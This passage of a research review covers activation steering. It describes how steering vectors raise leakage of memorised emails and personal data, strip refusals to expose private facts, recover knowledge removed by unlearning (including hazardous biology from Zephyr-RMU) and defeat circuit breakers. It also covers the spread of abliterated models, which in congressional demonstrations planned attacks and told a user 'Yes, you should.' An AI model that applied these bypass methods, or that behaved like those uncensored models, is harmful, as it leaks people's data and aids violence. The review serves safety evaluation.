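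The researchers found the entries in the activations that differed most between the two kinds of answer, then shifted those entries. The table shows how often this changed the answer as intended.

| Model and task | From reasoned to memorised | From memorised to reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, colours | 35.8% | 83.7% |
| GPT-2, addition | 67.6% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.2, colours | 50.9% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.2, addition | 66.7% | 92.3% |

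Steering can make a model give a memorised answer that it would not otherwise have given, although steering from memorised answers to reasoned ones was easier in every case. When the researchers steered towards memorised answers, between 18% and 33% of the outputs were neither the memorised answer nor the reasoned one. The memorised answers were only colours or codes that the researchers had planted in the training data.

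A vector for memorisation in general had less clear-cut effects on existing knowledge. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) computed this vector as the difference in mean activations between prompts that call for memory and prompts that call for reasoning. On idiom tasks, steering towards memorisation often improved performance slightly more than steering towards reasoning. But the best layer varied between languages and tasks, and steering at a poorly chosen layer could reduce performance. The paper concludes that memorisation and reasoning are not cleanly separable.

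The best evidence that steering can make models output more real training data comes from a 2026 paper by Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues, *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models*. They fine-tuned three models on two collections of real emails, one from the company Enron and one, called TREC, from members of the World Wide Web Consortium. They then tried to make the models output more of the email addresses, phone numbers and personal names in those collections.

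Difference-in-means worked poorly because models seldom write personal data, which makes it hard to collect enough examples. The researchers instead generated a large sample of text with each model, marked everything that looked like personal data, and used gradient descent to find vectors that made the marked tokens more likely. This did not require the original emails. They then generated 200,000 texts with and without the vectors and counted how many different items from the training emails appeared.

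The table gives the results for the Enron emails with simple random sampling.

| Model | Email addresses | Phone numbers | Personal names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | 2,428 → 2,442 | 1,957 → 2,045 | 21,651 → 21,767 |
| Phi-2 | 4,841 → 6,542 | 2,299 → 3,506 | 28,431 → 35,741 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7,944 → 4,472 | 3,330 → 1,709 | 27,227 → 33,857 |

Across both collections, adding the vectors increased the count in 15 of 18 comparisons with random sampling and in 12 of 18 with Private Investigator, an existing method that searches for effective prompts. The largest gain was in names from Llama-3-8B, which rose from 38,411 to 51,810. But the same model's output of email addresses from the TREC collection fell from 3,840 to 273 when the researchers combined the vectors with Private Investigator. Subtracting the vectors generally reduced leakage. In GPT-Neo, for example, it cut the number of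 Enron names found by random sampling from 21,651 to 18,089.

These vectors may mainly make a model write personal data of any kind more often. The marked examples included both real items from the training emails and invented ones, and a higher share of real items did not consistently improve the results. Marchyok and colleagues infer that the vectors use features common to real and invented items. An email address is also only a few tokens long, so once the model starts writing one, it can often complete it from its weights.

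The vectors may do more than this by also recreating the context in which the model learned an email address or phone number. Just before such an item appeared, the steered model's activations were between 1% and 54% more similar to those for the matching training text than activations under random sampling were. Even so, the experiment does not show that a fixed vector can prolong the recitation of a passage. The models had also just been fine-tuned on the emails, so they may have memorised them better than a typical released model would.

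Steering could also release memorised material indirectly, by removing the refusals that block it. Nakka, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage*, asked three chat models about public figures whose sexual orientation was a matter of public record. With steering, the models gave an answer for 80% to 96% of the people for whom they had previously given none. Among the people for whom steering produced an answer, GPT-4o-mini judged at least one answer factually correct for 69% to 90%.

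These rates overstate how much the models remembered, because the researchers tried 66 combinations of settings and counted a success if any of them worked. Such a question has few possible answers, so a model that guesses will often be right at least once. The researchers checked answers by hand only until they found ten accurate disclosures for each model. Some of these also named the person's partner, which is harder to guess. The experiment supports the idea that removing a refusal can expose memorised facts, but it did not measure whether the models repeated the wording of their training text.

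### Why a vector may prompt recall without supplying the text

To recite a passage, a model has to produce a different token at each step, but a fixed steering vector adds the same values to its activations every time. The vector could still make recitation more likely, but the exact words would have to come from the model's weights.

Huang, Yang and Potts tested how much of a passage an activation contains. They used two copies of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, only one of which had memorised the passages. They gave both copies the start of a passage and moved activations from the copy that had memorised it into the other copy. When they did this at the last layer, the other copy produced the next memorised token 85% of the time. But no transfer reliably produced more than one or two tokens, and the success rate was close to zero by four tokens.

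The activations at the prompt therefore do not seem to hold the whole passage. The model appears to reconstruct it token by token, partly from its general knowledge of language. The copy that had never seen the passages could predict about a quarter of the memorised tokens without any help. This experiment shows that an activation can carry little text into a model that lacks it, but does not rule out that steering could bring out more text from a model that has stored it.

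In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) found a similar limit with facts about a user. The method records how a remark such as "My dog's name is Pepper" changes a model's activations, stores the average change as a vector, and adds it back in a later conversation. Two Qwen3.5 models used the stored facts correctly and coherently in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96% to 98% when the facts were in the conversation. With stronger steering, the typical reply to a question about the dog's name was "I Pepper Pepper Pepper".

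Jumle argues that a stored vector keeps only what is the same for every later question. When a remark is in the conversation, the model's attention recomputes its effect on each question. If one question requires a shift of (1, 1) in the activations and another requires (1, −1), their average is (1, 0), which keeps what the two shifts share and loses how they differ. Broad preferences, such as being vegetarian, survived somewhat better because they affect many answers in the same way. On a scale from −1 to 1, stored preferences shifted the smaller model's recommendations by 0.20 in the right direction, compared with 0.72 when the preference was in the conversation.

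*Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) fitted a separate vector to each of many sentences, and a model steered with one of these vectors reproduced its sentence almost perfectly. Sentences from books were easier to reproduce than shuffled words, and gibberish was the hardest, so reproduction depended partly on what the model had already learned about language. Fitting a vector requires already having the sentence, so this method cannot discover unknown training text.

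A general direction can be enough to make a model use text it has already been given. *TASK Memory* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B written facts that contradicted what it had learned in training. With the text alone, the model's overall score was 0.811. Adding a separate vector for each fact raised the score to 0.919. Adding a single direction averaged over 300 facts instead raised it to 0.909, about nine tenths of that gain. The shared direction could not have identified any particular fact, so it probably made the model rely more on the text it was given.

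A model's weights and its prompt can also supply conflicting answers. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) studied this conflict in three small models. They computed the difference in mean activations between prompts with context relevant to the question and prompts with irrelevant context. When a prompt contained a plausible but false answer, the models normally repeated it. When steered in one direction along the activation difference, Gemma2-2B gave the true answer from its weights to as many as 66% of the questions in one test set.

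In the opposite test, the researchers mentioned the false answer only in a vague context that the models normally ignored. Steering made Gemma2-2B copy it for up to 34% of the questions. Although this success rate was lower, Farahani and colleagues say copying from the prompt is easier to induce than recall. Inducing copying took a tenth of the steering strength, barely reduced fluency and worked at several places in the prompt. Inducing recall worked only when they steered at the false answer itself, and it made the output less fluent.

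Steering towards recall reduced the model's attention to the false answer, and the model then produced the true answer from its weights. The vector changed which source the model used but did not supply the answer. Steering might work the same way for memorised passages, by suppressing whatever competes with recitation. However, the answers in this study were short names, so it does not show whether the effect would last for a whole passage.

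### How much text comes out without steering

Prompting alone can sometimes extract training text from an open-weight model. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books completely, including *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the first few words of that book, it reproduced almost all of it nearly word for word.

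With prompting alone, the two Pythia models that Zhang and colleagues studied also reproduced much of the test text, exactly completing 53% and 89% of the sequences. These rates don't apply to the models' training data as a whole. Steering can do little to increase the reproduction of text that a model already completes so readily.

The experiments with emails allow a more direct comparison between better prompts and steering. With random sampling, Llama-3-8B produced 27,227 names from the Enron emails. Private Investigator's prompts raised this to 38,411, while steering raised it to 33,857. Steering found more names than better prompts did on Phi-2, which produced 28,431 with random sampling, 28,664 with better prompts and 35,741 with steering. The two approaches also found partly different items, so steering may be useful to someone checking a model for leaks even when it finds fewer.

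Fine-tuning can make a model recite text in two ways. It can teach the model new text. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, reproduced all the personal records that it saw eight times. It can also make the model output text that it had already stored but did not normally produce. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) shows this with GPT-4o, whose weights are not public. Given a summary of *Between the World and Me* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, the ordinary version wrote a matching passage in its own words, while the fine-tuned version reproduced substantial parts of the original. The ordinary version also did not use the original wording of Sally Rooney's *Normal People* or Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

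The study measures the share of a book's words that appear in matching runs of at least a set length, excluding anything already in the prompt, so text the researchers supplied there cannot raise the score. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model in a similar way. Passages that a model reproduces only after fine-tuning would also allow a fair test of steering, because the model has evidently stored them and the starting score would be low.

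## Experiments that recover unlearned knowledge

Developers use unlearning to try to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain material, such as personal details, copyrighted stories or hazardous biology. Since 2024, researchers have used steering to recover facts from several unlearned models, so unlearning had hidden at least some of those facts without erasing them. Other attempts failed, and some unlearning methods seem to remove much more than others.

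### Suppression and erasure

Most unlearning is a form of fine-tuning. The developer chooses a forget set of material to delete and a retain set of related material to keep. Gradient ascent reverses normal training on the forget set, which makes the correct answers less likely. Preference methods train the model to favour another response, such as "I don't know". Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the activations for forget-set text toward a random target.

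None of these methods directly measures what stays in the weights. Suppose a model's stored knowledge adds 5 points to the correct answer's score, and the model gives that answer whenever the score is above 2. Unlearning could reduce the 5 to 0, which is erasure. It could also leave the 5 in place and train another part of the network to subtract 5, which is suppression. A user would see the same failure in both cases, but after suppression, cancelling the subtraction would bring the answer back.

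*Erase or Hide?* (2025) proposes that unlearning often leaves the neurons that hold the knowledge intact while training other neurons to suppress the answer. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) demonstrates something similar in a very small network, where a signal survived below the threshold needed to affect the output. Restoring one bias from an earlier version of the network partly exposed the signal. The study does not establish that language models behave the same way.

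Sometimes changing the prompt is enough to recover suppressed knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested an unlearned model on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. When the prompt included the start of the answer, up to where the author's name belonged, the model gave the right name about 90% of the time. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the usual phrasing of the answer and left the model's knowledge of the name largely intact.

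Steering is a useful test of unlearning because it involves no further training. If a deleted answer returns, it must have come from the weights, unless the steering vector carried it or the model guessed. Fine-tuning can recover more, but it may also reteach the facts. A failed steering attempt is weaker evidence, since another direction might have worked.

The main recovery studies use keyword searches, comparisons of meaning or multiple-choice questions to test whether facts return. These methods don't show whether deleted passages return word for word.

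### Harry Potter, invented authors and single facts

Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, began with a version of Llama-2-Chat that Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had trained to forget everything about Harry Potter. For each question, they prepared anonymised versions that replaced names from the books with unrelated ones. They then computed

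v = (activation for the question) − (mean activation for its anonymised versions).

The two kinds of question are worded similarly, so the difference vector should point toward the deleted topic. The researchers added it while the model produced the first token of its answer.

Even without steering, the unlearned model sometimes answered correctly. Someone who did not know the answer would have to pick it out from the wrong ones, so the researchers measured how easy that was. They sampled 2,000 answers to each of 62 questions and rated every answer by the frequency of its most common word. They calculated how well this rating separated correct answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The original model scored 0.98 and the unlearned model 0.75. Steering raised the unlearned model's score to 0.92.

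Counting words can identify the correct answer even when the model rarely gives it, so this result does not mean that steering recovered 92% of the facts. For example, if the correct answer is "Ron" and it appears in 100 of the 2,000 answers to a question, the model is right only 5% of the time, but the count still identifies "Ron" if no other word appears in more than 80. Steering made correct answers more frequent for many questions, but slightly less frequent for a few.

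The method failed in two other tests. On 40 TOFU questions about two invented authors, steering almost never made correct answers from the small model Phi-1.5 more frequent. The other test used ROME, a method that replaces a single fact with a false one, on 20 facts in GPT-2 XL. Steering made the false replacement less likely but did not restore the original. In the examples where the true answer was among the more likely tokens, it could already be guessed from the person's name, as a Korean mother tongue can be guessed from a Korean name.

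Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest the breadth of the topic explains the difference. A model learns about Harry Potter from books, scripts and articles, so many associations connect Harry to his best friend, and restoring some of them may be enough to recover the answer. By contrast, it learns an invented author's birthplace from one simple sentence. This explanation is plausible, but the three tests also used different models and unlearning methods, and only the invented authors were entirely new to the model before fine-tuning.

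### One direction, five languages

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (ICML 2026) reported much more success on TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions about each of 200 authors. They translated the questions from English into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on the answers. They then made the models unlearn the facts about two of the authors, mainly by training them to prefer responses such as "I'm not sure". A separate model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, and human reviewers agreed with it 89% of the time. For the Qwen model that had learned the facts in English, unlearning in English cut the score on those facts from 93 to about 3.

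Unlearning barely changed the activations in the early and middle layers, but changed them considerably in the later ones. This suggested that the model could still retrieve the facts but no longer turned them into answers. To find a direction for that change, the researchers went back to the model from before unlearning and made a copy of it unlearn other authors. They put the same English questions about those other authors to both versions and averaged the differences in activations. This gave a direction g, rescaled to length 1, which they subtracted from the activations of the model that had unlearned the original two authors:

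x′ = x − a‖x‖g

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the activation, so the shift grows in proportion to that length. The deleted facts were not used to compute g, so g could not supply the answers.

Steering recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in the Qwen model and 90% in the Gemma model, and it worked in all five languages. Random vectors of matched length also recovered a little, perhaps because they partly disrupted the suppression, but their effect was much smaller and less consistent.

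The table shows the best recovery scores from further tests. In the Qwen test, the researchers computed the direction from Chinese instead of English questions. In the Gemma tests, they used other unlearning methods, including negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the deleted answers less likely without teaching a replacement.

| Model and unlearning method | English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
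|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, "I don't know" training | 68% | 50% | 42% | 38% | 56% |
| Gemma2-9B, gradient ascent | 56% | 81% | 42% | 62% | 52% |
| Gemma2-9B, NPO | 69% | 63% | 58% | 66% | 51% |

The Gemma results matter because steering recovered much of the knowledge even after unlearning with gradient ascent and NPO, which do not teach the model to decline. Recovery after "I don't know" training would be less surprising, because that training teaches something close to a refusal, which a single direction might be able to undo.

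Xiang and colleagues chose the steering strength by testing it on the deleted facts, so they describe the results as an upper bound on what an attacker could extract. Each forget set consisted of simple facts about only two authors. The models had learned those facts through fine-tuning, and knowledge from pretraining may respond differently to unlearning.

The method is also of limited practical use as an attack, because computing the direction requires the model from before unlearning, and anyone who has that model can ask it the questions directly. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what unlearning leaves in the weights than of what an outsider could extract from them.

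In one case, asking questions in another language recovered knowledge that had been unlearned in English. When a Qwen model had learned the facts in all five languages, unlearning them in English lowered its English score from 95 to 7 but its Chinese score only from 100 to 92. Unlearning them in all five languages lowered every score to about 1 or less. A developer who tests unlearning in only one language could miss most of what remains.

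### Why the two TOFU experiments disagree

The most likely reason is that Seyitoğlu's vector pointed toward the topic of the question, while Xiang's pointed along the change that unlearning had made.

Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, one for the topic and one for suppression, and the model answers whenever the first exceeds the second by more than 1. The table shows what each method would do when the model is asked about a deleted author.

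| | Activation | First number minus second | Does the model answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | (3, 0) | 3 | Yes |
| After unlearning | (3, 4) | −1 | No |
| After adding the topic vector | (6, 8) | −2 | No |
| After subtracting the suppression vector | (3, 0) | 3 | Yes |

If the anonymised question produces (0, 0), the topic vector is (3, 4) − (0, 0) = (3, 4). Both activations come from the unlearned model, so the vector includes the suppression, and adding it strengthens that suppression. Xiang's method compares the same question before and after unlearning. The difference is (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4), which contains only the suppression.

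The topic vector could still work on the Harry Potter model if unlearning had weakened the link between the names and the topic without adding any suppression. A question might then produce (1, 0), which is slightly too weak to produce an answer. Adding the topic vector, which would also be (1, 0), would give (2, 0), which is strong enough.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) provides some support for this explanation. Zhong and Raghunathan compared a model's weights before and after unlearning, found the directions that had changed most, and removed those directions from the activations whenever the text triggered them unusually strongly. This largely failed on the same Harry Potter model. In one example, steering restored the title of the series, but the model named the wrong author and invented a planet as the home of one of the creatures. They suspect that unlearning had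 taught the model false beliefs, which would remain after any suppression was removed.

The topic vector worked on Harry Potter and failed on TOFU, while methods based on the change made by unlearning did the opposite. The comparison is loose because Seyitoğlu and colleagues needed only a detectable rise in how often the correct keyword appeared across thousands of samples, whereas Zhong and Raghunathan looked for correct answers.

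Other differences may also have contributed. Xiang and colleagues used larger models, steered throughout the answer instead of only at the first token, and tuned the steering strength on the deleted facts. No published experiment seems to have varied these factors one at a time.

### Unlearning as a safeguard against misuse

Unlearning matters most for open-weight models when it removes dangerous knowledge, because an attacker who removes the model's refusals should then gain little. Zhong and Raghunathan tested this use of unlearning on Zephyr-RMU, a 7-billion-parameter model that had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores about 25%, and general knowledge with MMLU.

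| | Biology | Cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| After unlearning | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| After steering | 56.2% | 34.3% | 57.0% |

The share of the lost performance that steering recovered in biology was

(56.2 − 31.2) / (63.7 − 31.2) ≈ 77%.

The same calculation gives 39% for cybersecurity. Without steering, the model often responded to hazardous questions with meaningless strings of tokens, and steering restored coherent answers. The unlearning had therefore left much of the biology knowledge in place. Like Xiang's method, this one compares the unlearned model with its predecessor, which in this case was already public. Multiple-choice scores also do not measure whether a model could guide someone through a dangerous procedure.

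The same method defeated circuit breaking, a related safeguard that trains a model to divert its activations when it starts to produce harmful content. When the researchers combined steering with a fixed opening for the answer, the model complied with 82% of harmful requests from HarmBench, compared with 0% for the fixed opening alone.

Some safeguards hide knowledge while the model runs, without further training. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (2026) examined a safeguard that holds biology-related sparse autoencoder features at fixed values. The researchers started with questions that the original model answered correctly in every order of the options, and found 91 cases in which the safeguard made the answer wrong. They restored the correct answer in 90 of these cases by searching for a further change to the activations, without reactivating the blocked features. However, an optimised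 change can be tailored to a single answer, so this is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than recovery with one general vector.

Steering along a single concept direction also does not seem to be a good substitute for unlearning. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tried adding and removing such directions in two 7-billion-parameter models. Scores for hazardous and general knowledge either stayed the same or fell together, so steering did not reduce hazardous knowledge alone.

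*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes RMU and NPO as erasure rather than suppression, because no prompt, password or other trigger recovers the knowledge, and a readout of the model's internals looks the same as it does for facts the model never knew. The paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. Its definition of erasure is reasonable for a hosted model, but for an open-weight model it leaves out the kind of access that Zhong and Raghunathan used.

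The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites a less favourable conclusion, that existing unlearning methods are about as fragile as ordinary safety training because both mainly obscure knowledge. The recovery of knowledge from Zephyr-RMU fits this view, but unlearning methods differ too much for it to apply to all of them.

### Methods that resist recovery

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) repeated Seyitoğlu's attack on three models that they had trained to forget Harry Potter, Star Wars or Shakespeare. Of five unlearning methods, only gradient ascent consistently reduced the attack's success to near chance in all three models.

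Llama-3-8B may have kept knowledge after gradient ascent that neither its answers nor the attack revealed. Peleg and colleagues also compared activations for questions about a topic with activations for anonymised versions of those questions. The differences point in similar directions if the model has learned about the topic, but in scattered directions if the topic is invented. After gradient ascent, Llama-3-8B's answers had no overlap with the correct ones, yet some measures of this pattern had hardly changed. Gradient ascent can also damage a model badly, which would make any attack less likely to succeed even if the knowledge remained.

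Scatter in a model's activations is not yet a dependable test of deletion. Across 44 to 45 unlearned models, putting examples in the prompt recovered less knowledge from models with more scatter, as one would expect. But by another measure of scatter, steering recovered more knowledge from models with more scatter. Peleg and colleagues suggest that scattered activations give an attacker more directions to exploit, though they have not tested this.

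A more direct test comes from Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They used three versions of a small Llama model: one trained on all of TOFU, one trained without the forget set, and one that had learned everything and then unlearned the forget set. They copied activations from either of the other two into the fully trained model, one layer at a time, and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. If the unlearned model's activations still carry the fact, the fall should be small. The erasure at a layer is

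erasure = (fall with the unlearned model) / (fall with the model that never saw the facts),

limited to values between 0 and 1. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to layers where the denominator is larger. Suppose the denominator is 2 at one layer and 1 at another, and the unlearned model causes falls of 0.5 and 0.7. The erasure values are 0.25 and 0.7, and the weighted average is (2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.4. Most of the knowledge would still be there.

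Lee and colleagues tested 150 unlearned models. The table shows each method's score at the settings that performed best on existing measures of forgetting, privacy and general ability.

| Method | How it trains the model | Erasure score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Imitates its own predictions, adjusted away from the deleted answers | 0.871 |
| AltPO | Prefers plausible alternative answers | 0.816 |
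| SimNPO | Makes deleted answers less likely, without a reference model | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | Prefers "I don't know" to the deleted answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | Pushes activations toward a random target | 0.667 |
| NPO | Makes deleted answers less likely, relative to a reference model | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | Combines gradient ascent with normal training on the retain set | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | Trains directly on "I don't know" | 0.251 |

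A threshold of 0.77 best separated models that had seen the facts from models that had not, and only UNDIAL and AltPO scored above it. UNDIAL did very poorly (0.091 out of 1) on tests of whether an outsider could tell that the model had trained on the deleted data, while AltPO scored 0.952. AltPO is therefore the most convincing example of deep unlearning in this comparison, although Lee and colleagues did not try to recover the facts by steering. IdkDPO, which is close to the main method in Xiang's study, scored below the threshold, which is consistent with how much Xiang's team recovered.

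An average score can hide large differences between types of question. In one IdkNLL model, yes-or-no questions scored 0.624, while questions about people's names scored 0.025. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" partly contradicts the answer "yes" but has no particular connection with a name, so training a model to give that reply to questions about names changes little beyond its output.

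Unlearning can also go too far. A model can fail every question about the deleted material and still differ clearly from one that never learned it. The erasure score cannot exceed 1, so it gives the same result for a model that matches one trained without the facts and for a model pushed far beyond that point. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measured how far the predictions of unlearned models were from those of a model retrained without the deleted data, where 0 means identical. On TOFU, gradient ascent and NPO ended at 0.7 to 1.2, compared with about 0.1 for methods that try to restore the model's earlier predictions.

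## Altered models in circulation

People who want a model that doesn't refuse rarely need to alter one themselves, because they can download thousands of versions that others have altered. Most are on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish AI models. Researchers and journalists can count these models and test a few, but they can seldom see who uses them or for what.

### Counts of altered models

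Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report published by WXXI News. NPR also reports that the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, found that abliterated models on the site outnumber those whose safeguards people removed in other ways. Fine-tuning, the main alternative, is older. According to the essay *What does abliteration actually cost*, a developer published a model fine-tuned on data without refusals in 2023, a year before Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction.

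NCITE (2026) gave a different count in September 2026, of more than 5,000 abliterated models, up from none in 2023. Three surveys cover models altered by any method. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored". Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, traced how models derive from one another and from training data. The most recent survey, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), used a language model to sort the results of keyword searches.

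| Source | Date | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 |
| NCITE | September 2026 | Abliterated models | More than 5,000 |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | Models whose names, tags or descriptions suggest altered safeguards | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | Models without effective safeguards | 11,598 |
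| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Altered models, copies, merged models and harmful datasets | 12,360 |

Lin and colleagues checked a random sample of 84 models from their list and found that all of them lacked safeguards. A sample that size makes it unlikely that more than about 3.5% of the list is wrong. But their definition includes models that never had safeguards, such as the original Mistral-7B, which alone had over 19 million downloads. Sokhansanj's search terms included "roleplay", which doesn't always mean someone removed a model's refusals.

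The totals also include many copies. 10a Labs found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies per original. Other people made the copies so that the models would run on ordinary computers. If NPR's figure of 6,000 abliterated models includes copies in the same proportion, roughly 1,800 of them are originals.

Hugging Face hosted over two million models when Sokhansanj collected the data, so the 8,608 altered models made up about 0.4% of them.

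### Automated tools and repackaging

Removing a refusal direction used to require a working knowledge of a model's internals. In late 2025, a programmer released a free tool that automates the process, which can now take as little as a few minutes, according to NPR. 10a Labs found that people published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before the tool's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts that had published at least one such model rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

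The tool probably explains only part of this growth. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period after its release, people were still making about 155 models a month by other means, well above the earlier 89. Some of those may also have been made with the tool, since 21% of all the originals showed no sign of how they were altered.

On the software-sharing site GitHub, 10a Labs counted about 30 new applications built on altered models per month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 per month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, before the automated tool appeared, when a popular program for running models at home was making altered models easy to install. 10a Labs concludes that developers respond more to ease of installation than to the number of models on offer. The timing is consistent with that conclusion but doesn't prove it.

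Copying also makes altered models hard to withdraw. Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, but 10a Labs reports that further copies still circulate. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they identified had spread to at least one of five other platforms.

### Downloads and users

Sokhansanj provides the most systematic download figures. The 8,608 models had 43.1 million downloads in total, not counting 837 models for which no figure was available. For comparison, the popular unaltered model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had 38.4 million.

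The 20 most downloaded accounts hosted 54% of the altered models but received 85.8% of the downloads, roughly five times as many per model as models from other accounts. The number of uploads is therefore a poor guide to how widely people use altered models, since one popular model could attract more users than thousands of new uploads.

Download counts can overstate or understate the number of people using a model. Someone who runs a model on rented computers may download it again each time a new machine starts. But a company can also download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, and people can share copies through other sites. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per user, so nobody outside Hugging Face can correct for this.

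Compressed copies made up 47.5% of the models in Sokhansanj's survey but only 10.1% of tracked downloads. This seems to conflict with 10a Labs' view that compression is what makes a model widely usable. However, Sokhansanj had to infer compression from labels, which are often missing.

### Behaviour of altered models

Few altered models have been independently tested. Casper and colleagues point out that these models are difficult to evaluate because they are numerous and varied, and new ones constantly appear. They also note that hosts can struggle to find models that break the hosts' rules.

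Sokhansanj tested 20 of the 8,608 altered models on 50 unsafe requests about fraud, disinformation and other subjects. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for five unaltered models. Smaller altered models sometimes complied as often as much larger ones. About 3% of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense, so the alterations had not generally broken the models. The responses were scored automatically, and the scores almost always matched Sokhansanj's own labels on a sample of 300.

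These averages may not describe the models that people download. The selection favoured large and recent models and took one from each family, regardless of popularity. Some of the 20 altered models were not made from any of the five unaltered ones, so part of the gap could reflect differences between the original models. The compliance figure also includes partial answers.

*Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) compared altered models with their originals. Alice, a company Orr co-founded that sells AI security services, used the automated tool on six models and gave them 110 dangerous requests, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons. The altered versions complied with 96% to 100% of the requests. Orr concludes that the tool removed strong safety training as easily as weak safety training. In Young's larger comparison, however, refusal rates after editing depended heavily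 on the model and the edit.

An "abliterated" label therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will answer everything, and none of these tests establishes whether the answers were correct.

### Demonstrations in Congress

On 22 April 2026, NCITE's researchers and students let members of the US House of Representatives question altered models at a closed-door session. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) reprints Politico's account. The researchers had asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on a public celebration in Washington. The ordinary model refused, but the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and received an answer in under three seconds. NCITE (2026) reported that Andy Ogles, who chairs the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee,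 was struck that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access".

The committee invited the group back on 1 September for an event open to all of Congress. According to NCITE, a congressional staffer at the event asked a model whether to carry out an attack the model had just planned, and it replied, "Yes, you should."

The demonstrations showed lawmakers that such models are easy to get and will produce plans for attacks. They could not show how much the plans would help an attacker, because nobody at the sessions tested them or compared them with what a web search would find. The organisers also concealed the models' names, so outsiders cannot repeat the exercise.

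The staffer's exchange illustrates another concern, that the models encourage users. Samuel Hunter, one of the project's leaders, told NPR that this worried him more than the information the models gave, especially if the user has nobody else to talk to. Encouragement could do harm even when the technical advice is poor, but tests that measure only refusal do not detect it.

### Altered models as a paid service

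Most people do not own enough computing power to run a large altered model at home, but they can use one through a hosted service. At the end of August 2026, Abliteration, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, began offering a version of Z.AI's recent open-weight model GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Customers can use it through a web browser or connect their own software to it.

The company says the model is for offensive security work, red teaming (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses) and testing AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. The company's own page, *OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*, also advertises the service for producing training data, including examples that other models refuse to write. Training a filter to recognise threats, for instance, requires many examples of threats.

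SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* summarises a TechCrunch report on the launch. A co-founder, identified only as Devon, argued that defenders need to model bad actors to "move as fast as possible". But the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks, so it could not reliably tell defenders from attackers.

As the host, Abliteration can filter requests, but it seems to do so sparingly. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models won't produce text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm, and SC Media reports that Abliteration was working on preventing violence. Customers can also set their own rules for what the model may answer. These rules could help a bank stop its employees from misusing the model, but they offer little protection against a customer who intends harm.

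Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicted that people would use them for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it alarming that American companies were selling access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Some security firms found such tools valuable for advanced red teaming, while others preferred to fine-tune existing models themselves.

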